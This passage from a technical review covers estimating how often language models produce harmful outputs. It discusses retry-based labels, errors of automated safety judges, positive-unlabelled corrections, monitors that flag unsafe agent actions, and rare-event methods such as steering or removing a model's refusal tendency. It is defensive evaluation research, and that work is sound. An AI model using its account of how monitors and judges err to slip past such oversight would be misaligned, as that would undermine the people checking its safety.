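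Other audits found a similar imbalance. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tests AI agents with memory, counted 112 false alarms and 2 misses in one set of responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an automated judge flagged responses to harmful requests, many produced under attack. People read 6,642 flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to err. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after.

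### Can repeated judgments reveal the judge's errors?

Latent-class models are used to estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. The judge rates each response several times, and the model treats the true label as an unobserved class. If the ratings are independent given the true label, the number of flags per response follows a mixture of two binomials, one for harmful responses and one for acceptable ones. Estimating the error rates from this mixture requires at least three ratings per response, by Blischke's theorem. The judge must also flag harmful responses more often than acceptable ones, because the flag counts alone don't identify which group is harmful.

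The weak point is the assumption that repeated ratings are independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference. On the main benchmark, ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The binomial model, which assumes independence, treated consistent ratings as accurate and so underestimated the judges' error rates. Its 95% intervals missed the true false acceptance rate in all 42 settings.

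Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation, which raises the number of ratings needed to five. On the main benchmark, the intervals then contained the true value in about 90% of cases, but they were roughly twelve times as wide. Where the judge did better than chance, human labels for a tenth of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The human labels did not improve the ranking of individual answers, which a classifier's training labels depend on.

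A developer should not apply such a model to the retries themselves. Ratings of one response share a true label, but each retry produces a new response, which may be harmful even if the others were not. A model that assumes one true label per prompt would tend to treat a single flag in 150 runs as a judging error, and so discard the rare failures that the retries were meant to find.

If the errors can depend on each other in any way, even the share of true positives is unknown. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, since a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth could have produced any set of ratings. What restores some information is an outside limit on the judge's errors. If at most a share a of safe prompts gets a false flag, and a share F of all prompts has a flag, the share of prompts that really fail is at least

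(F − a)/(1 − a).

On AIRBench after 150 runs, F is 27.3% for Qwen and 5.1% for Gemma. With a limit of 5%, at least 23.5% of prompts really fail for Qwen, which is still far more than the five-run labels show. For Gemma, that minimum is only 0.1%.

### Checking the flagged responses

The most direct remedy is to judge every flagged response again before it changes a prompt's label to 1. This takes little work when failures are rare. In Gemma's long round, the judge flagged about 5,400 of 854,100 responses, and these came from 290 prompts. One confirmed failure is enough to label a prompt 1, so a human reviewer could often stop after one or two responses per prompt.

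A second automated judge with the same 0.5% error rate would reduce false labels at 150 runs from 53% of safe prompts to 0.4%, but only if its errors were independent of the original judge's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests that several judges got wrong almost unanimously. Asking the same judge again would help even less. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated verdicts on one prompt measures only the randomness of the judge's sampling.

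*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. With φ at 0.5%, requiring two flags in 150 runs would cut false labels from 53% to 17%. But it would also discard many real failures, a loss that confirming each flag avoids. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 runs but only a 44% chance of failing at least twice.

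Neither remedy recovers failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses a quarter of them at random, this has the same effect as lowering p by a quarter, and a third more retries would make up for it. If it always labels a certain kind of harmful response as safe, no number of retries will correct that. Someone therefore also has to check a random sample of the unflagged responses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits with known selection probabilities, because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging and don't in general carry over from one agent to another.

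The scarcity of failures also limits such audits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labelled sample, many automated verdicts, and limits on the judge's error rates, and warns that its estimates become weak when the human sample contains few failures. A random sample of 1,000 Gemma responses from AIRBench would contain about six that the judge had flagged.

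## Have the corrections been tested on labels like these?

No published study appears to have applied PU or missing-data corrections to safety labels from a fixed number of runs and then checked the results against much deeper sampling. A developer could do this with existing AIRBench data by training on the five-run round and checking the predictions against the 150-run round. The nearest evidence comes from false alarms by agent monitors, labels for steps in mathematical reasoning, advertising clicks that arrive late, and software tests that fail at random. Corrections improved the classifiers in the first three areas, but under easier conditions than those for rare safety failures. For software tests, researchers have mostly measured how wrong the labels are.

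### False alarms from agent monitors

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, work with monitors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and raise an alarm if something looks unsafe. In their four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39% to 58% of the alarms were false. They wanted to rank the alarms so that human reviewers would see the false ones first, so "positive" here means safe. For each combination, the known positives are 40 records that raised no alarm and that someone has verified as safe. The unlabelled examples are the records that raised alarms.

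As with finite-retry labels, the known positives are a biased sample. The monitor accepted all of them, while Yan and colleagues are looking for the safe records it rejected. The bias is even more extreme than with retries, where a prompt that rarely fails still has a small chance of a label of 1. A false alarm has no chance of being among the known positives, so weighting by the detection probability could not work.

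The method starts by training a classifier to separate the known safe records from the alarms, which teaches it how the monitor selects records to flag. The method then moves each safe example towards the boundary between the two groups, so that it resembles a record the monitor nearly flagged. Alarms are treated as negatives, but those that could plausibly be false are given less weight. Several models trained in this way rank the alarms, another model learns from their median ranking, and a last step adjusts the order using relations between the alarms.

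The table compares this method with the monitors' own scores, three of the eight PU methods tested, and a second judge (Qwen2.5-7B) that read each record again. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision from the top of the ranking down. A random order would score a little under 0.5, because 239 of the 510 alarms were false. The last column gives the number of false alarms among the first 27 alarms reviewers would see. The trained methods' results are averages over three training runs.

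| Ranking method | AUPRC | False alarms in the first 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12.0 |
| nnPU | 0.534 | 12.7 |
| Dist-PU | 0.578 | 16.0 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 17.0 |
| Second judge | 0.578 | 18.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.644 | 22.7 |

The new method scored 5 to 17 points higher than the eight PU baselines. But nnPU, which assumes that the known positives are representative, did no better than the monitor's own score, and its first 27 alarms contained about as many false ones as a random selection would. The second judge needed no training, and on AUPRC it matched or beat every PU baseline except PULDA.

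A larger test on 4,054 alarms gave a similar result. The new method found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue, compared with 66 for PULDA.

Much of the gain came from parts of the method that have little to do with the biased sample. A basic PU model had an AUPRC of 0.584. Moving the safe examples and protecting plausible false alarms added 0.019, combining several models added another 0.016, and the final adjustment added 0.025. More labels also helped. The full method reached only 0.593 with 10 verified records per combination instead of 40, and it reached 0.665 with 80.

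The study supports the idea that a correction designed for a particular selection process can outperform one that assumes random selection. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because nearly half of its unlabelled examples were positives. With that many positives, a better ranking improves results within the first few dozen alarms. By contrast, fewer than 4% of Gemma's AIRBench prompts with five clean runs failed in the long round.

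### Reasoning steps labelled by any success

A process reward model is a classifier that scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so developers often have a language model complete the solution several times from each step. They label the step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. This is the rule for finite-retry labels with success in place of failure, so p here is the chance that a single completion succeeds.

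The difference is that developers want the label to show whether the step is correct, but p measures how well a particular model can continue from it. A correct step gets a 0 if every completion goes wrong later, which is the equivalent of a hidden failure. An incorrect step gets a 1 if one completion corrects the mistake. Finite-retry safety labels have no errors of this second kind if the judge is perfect. More runs also bring a safety label closer to the truth, whereas Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that step labels deviate considerably from human ones however many completions are sampled.

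Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps, using eight completions for each, and tried two corrections. The first uses a language model to find completions that reached the right answer by revising the step being labelled, and stops counting them as successes. The second retrains the classifier in rounds. After each round, the classifier's score replaces a step's label if the two differ by more than a threshold, which falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

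The classifiers were tested on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each solution. The F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on fully correct ones, rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both. The practical benefit was smaller when the classifier chose the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 71.5% with the raw labels, below the 72.7% for the model's single greedy answer. Both corrections together raised it to 75.9%, but taking the majority answer without a classifier gave 75.8%.

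The first correction removes false 1s, so it does little for hidden failures. The retraining method could do harm. Suppose a kind of prompt has p = 0.001 and gets five runs, so an accurate classifier scores it 0.005. If one of these prompts fails during testing, its label of 1 is far from its score, and the method would replace the label with 0.005. The false 0s are close to the score and would stay. The method would work well for prompts with p = 0.5, because the score is 0.97 and the few false 0s would rise to that value. Retraining on the classifier's own scores pushes labels towards the usual result for similar prompts, which for rare failures is a test with no failures.

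*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same labelling rule, again with eight completions, but adjusts for how good the completing model is. It estimates how often the model answers each question correctly from the start, and keeps the questions where this rate is high. For steps near the first apparent error, it replaces the yes-or-no label with the step's success rate divided by the model's success rate on the question, capped at 1. If half of the completions from a step succeed, and the model solves the question half of the time, the step counts as fully correct.

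On ProcessBench, this reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper's headline gain in F1, from 19.9 to 59.1, compares the trained classifier with an untrained model prompted to find errors. A fairer comparison is between two classifiers trained on 100,000 examples each, with help from the same stronger model. F1 was 52.5 without the adjustment and 60.8 with it.

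Dividing by a success rate resembles dividing by the label frequency c, with a separate value for each question. Ding and colleagues can measure each question's success rate because they sample 64 or 128 answers to it, so the correction depends on many extra runs. They also improve the labels by leaving out questions on which the model rarely succeeds. The equivalent in a safety test would be to leave out the kinds of prompts that rarely produce a failure, which is where most of the hidden failures are.

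*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, with 16 completions per step. Training on a random quarter of the solutions was only moderately worse than training on all of them, so adding more labels of the same quality helped little. Training on a tenth of the data, selected using the success counts, worked as well as training on the full set.

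Li and colleagues favour solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps, and in which the steps labelled correct have high success rates. They argue that a label of 1 based on only a few successes in 16 behaves like a wrong label, because the model probably succeeded by accident, for example by repairing an error later. In a safety test, however, one confirmed failure in 16 runs proves that the prompt can fail, and this is the most valuable kind of label for learning about rare failures. A developer who used the same selection rule would discard such labels.

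### Clicks that arrive late

Online advertising has a version of this problem in which the limit is on time instead of retries. A system that shows an advertisement has to be trained right away on whether the user clicked, but some clicks come minutes, hours or even a day later. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, compared five loss functions for this problem at Twitter. They could not wait for complete labels because even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging.

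One of the five, the delayed feedback loss, comes from earlier work on purchases that follow a click. It trains one model for whether the event will ever happen and another for how long it takes. If a share ψ of similar users will eventually act, at a constant rate λ, the chance of having seen nothing after time t is

(1 − ψ) + ψ · exp(−λt).

This is the model from the section on modelling the retries that includes a never-failing group, with exp(−λt) in place of (1 − p)^k. It accounts for recent advertisements being less likely than old ones to have their true labels. Another of the five is a PU loss with a constant label frequency.

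The delayed feedback loss was the most accurate on a public dataset with a simple linear model, but on Twitter's own data with a deep network, it did worse than the PU loss and two other losses that reweight or rescale the predictions. In live tests, Ktena and colleagues measured 55% more revenue per thousand requests than with ordinary log loss.

The PU loss's strong result is less encouraging for safety tests because almost no positive in Twitter's data stays hidden for good. Every advertisement enters the training data immediately as a negative, and enters again as a positive if the user clicks. If users eventually click on 20 of 100 advertisements, the model sees 100 negatives and 20 positives and learns a click rate of 1/6. Dividing that by the learned rate of non-clicks, 5/6, gives the true click rate of 20%, without any assumption about which clicks come late. A failure that a safety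 test misses doesn't enter the data again as a positive unless someone runs the prompt again or notices the failure in deployment.

The late labels also let an advertising company check its corrections, because within days it knows nearly all the clicks its model should have predicted. A safety tester who stops at five runs never learns which 0s were wrong.

### Software tests that fail at random

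A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. Developers usually check for flakiness by rerunning a failed test. If any rerun passes, the test is flaky, and if none does, they treat the failure as a real fault in the code. Treating it as a real fault has the same weakness as a safety label of 0, because a few tries can miss a rare outcome. For example, a test that passes one time in ten would fail three reruns in a row 73% of the time.

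*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier project, FlakeFlagger, ran the test suites of 24 software projects 10,000 times and still did not find every flaky test. Running the suites fewer times missed many tests that failed only rarely.

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, reran failed jobs from ten open-source projects up to ten times, stopping at the first success. They chose a limit of ten because 99% of the flaky jobs in a preliminary analysis had succeeded within five reruns. But that figure covers only jobs that eventually succeeded, so it leaves out the flaky jobs that are hardest to catch. They then inspected by hand a random 50 of the jobs that had failed every rerun and found that four were flaky.

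The ten projects had 61,350 failed jobs, of which reruns had shown 4,193 to be flaky. If four in 50 (8%) of the remaining 57,157 were also flaky, there would be about 4,600 hidden cases, more than all the known ones. The sample of 50 is too small for a firm estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%, or roughly 1,300 to 11,000 jobs. Even so, labels can miss a large share of the positives even when the error rate among the 0s is low, as they did for Gemma on AIRBench.

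Better labels did not make up for classifiers having too little information. Flakify, a detector that uses only a test's code, had a published F1 score of 0.79 on the FlakeFlagger labels (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for flaky tests). Rahman and colleagues later found that its evaluation had carried over a trained model from one round of testing to the next, so the model was scored on some tests it had already been trained on. When Gültekin and colleagues fixed this and reran the detector, the score fell to 0.64. When they also kept each software project entirely in either the training or the test data, it fell to 0.07, below the 0.14 that calling every test flaky would have scored.

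They then built their own dataset of 54,468 tests. Developers had confirmed the flaky ones, and the others had given the same result in 500 runs. When the training and evaluation data came from different projects, two detectors scored 0.035 and 0.070, while labeling every test as flaky scored 0.054. When tests from the same project appeared in both sets, the same detectors scored 0.746 and 0.686.

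Flaky tests wrongly labeled 0 cannot explain the collapse, because the detectors found only 2% and 12% of the confirmed flaky tests, and this share does not depend on the other labels. Gültekin and colleagues conclude that the code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky, since flakiness also depends on the environment in which the test runs. The same detectors found 261 of 263 flaky tests on another benchmark, where most flaky tests have causes visible in the code.

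A safety classifier could fail in the same way if its features carry little information about p, and no correction to the labels would help. A developer also has to keep all variants of a request together, in either the training data or the test data, as Broadwater and Broadwater did. Otherwise the classifier may score well by recognising requests it has already seen.

Researchers could not make any of these three-way comparisons between labels, features and test procedure with only the original few reruns. With so few, even a correct prediction can look like a mistake. In *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*, An, Yoon and colleagues (2023) built a detector for SAP HANA, a large commercial database whose developers rerun failed tests three times. The detector compares the error message of a new failure with those of earlier flaky ones. They stored only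 the messages of flaky failures because "a finite number of reruns can only prove flakiness, not non-flakiness".

The detector had a precision of about 96%. An and colleagues examined 82 of its false positives, which were failures that it called flaky although all three reruns had failed. In 39 cases, developers had reviewed the results and accepted the code change anyway, which suggested that the failure was not a real fault. Technical problems ruled out 15 of these. An and colleagues reran the other 24 and found that all were flaky, so at least 29% of the 82 apparent mistakes were correct predictions.

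### Measuring precision and recall with flawed labels

The same thing happens when a developer tests a safety classifier on finite-retry labels. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that can fail, and recall is the share of failing prompts that the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flagged exactly the AIRBench prompts that failed in the 150-run round. Its precision measured against the five-run labels would be only 49% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma, because most of its apparent false alarms would be hidden failures.

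Flawed test labels can also make a bad classifier look better than a good one. In the earlier example, half of the failing prompts had p = 0.5 and the other half had p = 0.01. The table compares a classifier that flags only the half that fails often with one that flags both halves. Neither flags any prompt that never fails. The test labels come from five runs.

| | Flags only the frequent half | Flags both halves |
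|---|---|---|
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 50% | 100% |
| Measured precision | 97% | 51% |
| Measured recall | 95% | 100% |
| Measured F1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The classifier that misses half of the failing prompts has a measured recall of 95%, because 95% of the prompts labelled 1 come from the half it flags.

The standard correction for PU data again assumes SCAR. The labelled failures are then a random sample of all failures, so the share of them that the classifier flags is the true recall, and this figure needs no correction. Measured precision is too low by a factor of c, because only a share c of the failing prompts it flags have a label of 1. Therefore

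true precision = measured precision / c = π · recall / (share of prompts flagged),

where π is the share of prompts that can fail.

A similar argument corrects the AUC. Compare the score of a random labelled failure with that of a random prompt from the whole set. With probability 1 − π, the second prompt is a true negative, and the failure scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability π it is another failure, and each of the two is equally likely to score higher. The measured value is then

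(1 − π) · AUC + π/2.

A developer who knows π can solve this equation for the true AUC. If π is 27%, the share of Qwen's prompts that failed in the long round, even a perfect ranking would have a measured AUC of only 0.86.

In the example above, c is 0.51. Dividing the measured precision by c gives the correct value, 100%, for the classifier that flags both halves. For the other classifier it gives 190%, which is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that SCAR does not hold. The developer would get no such warning from the measured recall of 95%, which the correction does not change. The corrected AUC would probably also be too high, because the labelled failures are mostly the frequent ones, which are easier for a classifier to rank. Weighting each labelled failure by 1/e would give the correct recall of 50%, but the developer would again have to estimate e and put large weights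 on a few rare failures.

An and colleagues' approach of rerunning the apparent false positives corrects precision without these assumptions. If the classifier flags few prompts, running each of them many more times takes little compute. The approach does not correct recall, because it does not rerun the unflagged prompts, which include the failures the classifier missed.

### Choosing a method without confirmed negatives

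A developer using PU learning also has to choose a method and its settings, often without confirmed negatives to compare them on. This choice can matter more than whether to correct the labels at all. The AUPRC of the eight baselines ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 on one of Yan and colleagues' four combinations. Averaged over all four, only Dist-PU and PULDA clearly improved on the monitor's own score. Five others were within half a point of it, and DC-PU was six points below.

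Yan and colleagues could see these differences because their benchmarks came with true labels, which they kept hidden until every ranking was final. A developer without true labels might set aside some of the known positives and pick the method that recognises them best. For agent alarms, those are records that the monitor accepted, so this test would favour a method that copies the monitor's judgement, including the mistakes the developer wants to find. With finite-retry labels, this test would favour a method that finds frequent failures. In the table above, a developer who chose by measured F1 would pick the classifier that misses half the failing prompts.

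The best method can also depend on how many cases people have time to review. In Yan and colleagues' test, PULDA found more false alarms than Dist-PU in the first 5% and the first 10% of the queue, but slightly fewer in the first 20%.

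## When is it better to buy more retries than to correct the labels?

More retries are better than a correction when the developer wants to find the failing prompts, or doesn't know how many failures the short test missed. A correction is enough if the classifier's features determine each prompt's failure probability p. Otherwise the developer needs some long tests to work out the correction, and has to decide which prompts to run again and how many times.

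### More prompts or more runs per prompt?

Suppose a tester can do at most 100,000 runs, 10% of prompts have p = 0.01, and the rest never fail. The table compares four ways to use the runs.

| Prompts × runs each | Failing prompts found | Share of failing prompts missed | Share of 0 labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 1 | 100 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 20,000 × 5 | 98 | 95% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 63 | 37% | 3.9% |
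| 333 × 300 | 32 | 5% | 0.5% |

Every row has about 100 failing responses, or 0.1% of the runs. With five runs per prompt, nearly every failure comes from a different prompt. With 100 runs per prompt, many failures come from the same prompts, so the tester finds fewer failing prompts but can trust the 0s more.

A tester who only wants the average failure rate should test more prompts. For n random prompts with k runs each, the variance of the estimated rate is

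Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk).

The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second depends only on the total number of runs. In this example, the standard error is 10% of the true rate with five runs per prompt and 14% with 100. Some repeats can still help show how precise an average is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, its confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

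The best choice for training a classifier depends on whether its features determine p. If they do, the 98 failing prompts from the wide test are more useful than the 63 from the deep test because they cover more kinds of wording. The likelihoods for retries then put the scores on the right scale.

If the features don't determine p, the tester needs prompts that fail more than once. Suppose every prompt had p = 0.001, which gives the same average rate as the original example. Within 1,000 deployed runs, 63% of prompts would then fail at least once, compared with 10% in the original example. The wide test would find about 100 failing prompts instead of 98, and would rarely find one that failed twice, compared with about two such prompts in the original example. The deep test would find 95 failing prompts instead of 63, and about five that failed more than once instead of 26, so only the deep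 test clearly separates the two cases.

Some evidence for using more retries per prompt comes from a different task, predicting the length of a model's response. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) kept the total number of training responses fixed and compared predictors trained on several responses to each of fewer prompts with one trained on a single response to every prompt. On one dataset, training on three responses to each of about 1,263 prompts reduced the mean absolute error for Qwen from 67.9 to 57.8. The predictors may also differ in other ways. More importantly, every response has a length to learn from, whereas most responses to a prompt that rarely fails look the same as responses to a safe prompt.

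### Testing in two stages

A tester can also run many prompts a few times each, then spend the remaining runs on the prompts that look most likely to fail. In the example above, suppose the tester runs 5,000 prompts five times each and spends the other 75,000 runs on 500 of the clean prompts, at 150 runs each. If the tester picks the 500 at random, the two stages together find about 62 failing prompts. With a ranking 2.5 times better than chance, they find nearly 120, more than any row of the table.

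Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench classifier, an XGBoost model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, produces such a ranking from the five-run outcomes alone.

The tenth of clean prompts that the classifier ranked highest contained 201 of Qwen's hidden failures (25.4%, 95% CI 23.1% to 28.2%) and 40 of Gemma's (18.7%, 95% CI 13.4% to 23.6%), compared with 10% expected by chance. The table compares this classifier with simpler rules. Each number is the failure rate in the top tenth divided by the rate among all clean prompts.

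| How the clean prompts were ranked | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

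The two similarity rules did nearly as well as the main XGBoost classifier. Its confidence intervals, 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, include both rules' results, so the experiment doesn't establish that a trained classifier is better. The most useful features also differed between models. The 35 text features alone gave 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma.

These results suggest that uncorrected labels can be useful for ranking prompts. The similarity rules use the finite-retry labels without correction, and they still put more than twice the average share of Qwen's hidden failures in the top tenth. Dividing by a constant label frequency doesn't change a ranking, so a developer who only wants to know where to test next can skip that correction. But Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish that a prompt is safe.

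The advantage was smaller on StrongREJECT. Without a safety prompt, the top tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures under one judge and 2 of 16 under the other, which is close to chance.

Even on AIRBench, concentrating on the top tenth may not have been the best way to use the runs. Testing the 493 prompts in Qwen's top tenth 150 times each takes about 74,000 runs, enough to run every clean prompt 15 more times. The beta-binomial model fitted earlier to the five-run totals predicts that spreading the runs evenly this way would find about 290 hidden failures, compared with the 201 in the top tenth. For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 50, compared with 40. Many of AIRBench's hidden failures are frequent enough to show up in a few more runs, unlike those in the worked example, where p is only 0.01. An even spread would mostly find these more frequent failures and leave the rarest ones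 hidden. Broadwater and Broadwater don't claim to have found the best allocation. A tester could also combine the two approaches by giving 30 or 50 runs to a larger share of the ranking.

Other methods choose the next prompt after every run, which can leave parts of a benchmark untested for a while. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a greedy rule and applies it to the harmful requests of JailbreakBench. After as many runs as there were prompts, the rule had tried only 26% of the prompts. It had tried 51% after twice as many runs, and all of them by four times as many. Until a prompt is tried, its estimate comes only from the prior assumptions.

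### How many queries does a search for positives take?

Mansouri and colleagues use the coin-toss model described earlier to analyse theoretically how much work such a search takes. In *active PU learning*, the learner chooses which examples to query. Only positive examples can reveal their labels, and they do so with probability ω. For a safety test, one query would be k runs of a prompt, and ω would be the detection probability.

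The learner starts with a family of possible classifiers and removes those that call too many examples positive, which requires knowing the share of positives, π. It then asks only about examples on which the remaining classifiers disagree. Each positive it finds rules out every classifier that calls that example negative. Up to a constant, the number of queries is at most

ln(1/ε) · θ² · (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω,

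where ε is the error rate the developer will accept, δ is the chance of missing that target, d measures the complexity of the classifier family and θ measures how much of the data similar classifiers can disagree about. This is θ/ω times the classic bound for active learning with ordinary labels.

The factor of 1/ω means that the learner needs more queries when the detection probability is low. If p = 0.01, a query of five runs has an ω of 0.049, so it takes about 20 queries of failing prompts, or 102 runs, to reveal one failure. A query of 100 runs has an ω of 0.63, so it takes about 158 runs per revealed failure. If the tester stops each query at the first failure, it takes an average of 1/p, or 100, runs to reveal a failure with either query size. Changing k therefore doesn't avoid the large number of runs that a small p requires, but the learner can save runs by choosing better prompts.

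If the learner doesn't know π, the bound has a second term,

θ · (d ln(θ/π) + ln(1/δ)) / (π²ω),

for estimating ω. With the shares of AIRBench prompts that failed in the long round, 1/π² is 13 for Qwen but 385 for Gemma. The term does not depend on ε, so the learner pays this cost even for a rough classifier.

These bounds show how the amount of testing needed grows, but a tester can't use them to set a budget. They assume that ω is the same for every positive and that some classifier in the family makes no errors. They also allow only one coin toss per example, so repeating a query would give the same answer, whereas each retry is a new toss. The theory therefore covers which prompt to test, but not whether to test a new prompt or rerun an old one.

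### How large should a deeply tested random subset be?

Testing a random subset of prompts many times gives a direct estimate of the label frequency c. The developer can also use these prompts to check any classifier, corrected or not, if they are kept out of the training data.

The precision of the subset's estimate depends mainly on how many hidden failures the subset contains. With h hidden failures, the 95% margin on the estimated share of wrong 0s is roughly 2/√h relative to the estimate, so 100 hidden failures give about ±20% and 25 give about ±40%. At AIRBench's rates of wrong 0s, 16.0% for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma, finding 100 hidden failures would take about 620 random clean prompts for Qwen and 2,600 for Gemma, or about 93,000 and 393,000 runs at 150 runs per prompt. If only one clean prompt in 1,000 had a hidden failure, it would take 100,000 prompts and 15 million runs. Checking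 a correction separately for each topic requires a similar number of hidden failures in every topic.

The number of runs per prompt also matters, because testing a subset of prompts can still miss failures within it. A prompt that fails with probability p = 0.001 per run has an 86% chance of passing all 150 runs. To check a forecast for 10,000 deployed runs without further assumptions, the tester has to run each prompt up to 10,000 times, so 300 prompts could take 3 million runs.

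Even a small subset can put an upper limit on the share of clean prompts that would fail in the long test. If none of 300 random clean prompts fails, that share is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But a small subset gives little information about uncommon kinds of prompt. If one kind makes up one prompt in 2,000, a random subset of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none.

This can also offset the caution in some forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, study a method that uses the highest failure scores in an evaluation set to predict failures in deployment. It typically predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake, but an evaluation set that misses a rare kind of input that often causes failures offsets that bias.

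The top tenth of a ranking can't replace a random subset, since its prompts fail more often than the rest. A tester can use both, but has to record how each prompt was chosen, or the unequal testing will bias the results. Prompts can also have different chances of being selected if the tester knows those chances, as in Davidov and colleagues' budgets for calibrated bounds.

Six hundred prompts with many retries each would usually be too few to train a good classifier for rare failures. It makes sense to train on the larger set of prompts with few retries each, and to use the six hundred to check whether the labels need correcting and whether the correction worked.

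### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Developers with access to a model's weights can often measure a small p with far fewer runs than plain retries would take. *Importance sampling* draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often. It then weights each failure by how likely the original model was to write the same response:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ P(response)/Q(response), summed over the failures among n samples.

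Let P be the probability under the original model and Q the probability under the proposal. Suppose failures have a total probability of 0.0001 under P and 0.1 under Q, and the ratio P/Q is the same for every failure. About 50 of 500 samples from the proposal will fail. Each failure is weighted by P/Q, which is 0.001, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original failure probability of 0.0001. With 500 plain retries from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

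Angell and colleagues create their proposal using *activation steering*. They calculate the average difference in the model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model writes. They can keep the proposal close to the original model by mixing the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same proposal for every request.

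The main danger is a failure that the original model sometimes produces but the proposal almost never does. The samples will probably not include it, so the estimate will usually be too low. If one sample does include it, its weight can be enormous, because the weight is a product of probability ratios over tokens and small differences compound. For example, if the original model's probability is 5% higher than the proposal's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000.

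The judge's errors can also get large weights. Many safe responses are more likely under the original model than under the proposal, so their weights are above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such response in 500 samples, the estimate rises by more than 0.002, which is 20 times the true value in the example above.

Two other methods measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to the original model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* blends the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. As the blend moves towards the original, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line, which the method extends to the original model. In a test close to the problem of finite-retry labels, the method predicted which harmful requests, after 100 refusals in a row, would get at least one harmful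 answer in 100,000 runs. It separated these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. But the straight line is only an observed pattern, and the extrapolation could be wrong if the less safe model fails in different ways from the original.

Reichherzer and colleagues get their less safe model by reversing the changes that safety fine-tuning made to the token probabilities. In their method, ALE, they first look for a suitable reversal strength without judging any responses. They then judge a single batch of 1,024 responses and use the token probabilities of the failures to estimate the slope of the line. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting.

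In the same study, reweighting failed on a coding task where the amplified model produced none of the programs that made up the target's known failures. Two importance-sampling estimates were below 2% of the directly counted rate, while extrapolation was 31% too high. On tasks where the amplified model did produce the same failures, importance sampling was usually closer than extrapolation, which was once five times too high. A developer can't tell which case applies without already knowing the target's failures.

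In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not use a proposal. They generate many responses in parallel with the original model, pausing at intervals to group them by the model's internal activity or by a harmfulness score. They then copy responses in groups that have few, remove some from crowded groups, and adjust the responses' weights to keep each group's total probability the same. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, but a poor grouping wastes runs. With the harmfulness score alone, the method was less efficient than plain sampling.

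This method's samples stay useful if the definition of a failure widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the score that counts as toxic, two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low from their old samples. Most versions of the new method were within about 2%.

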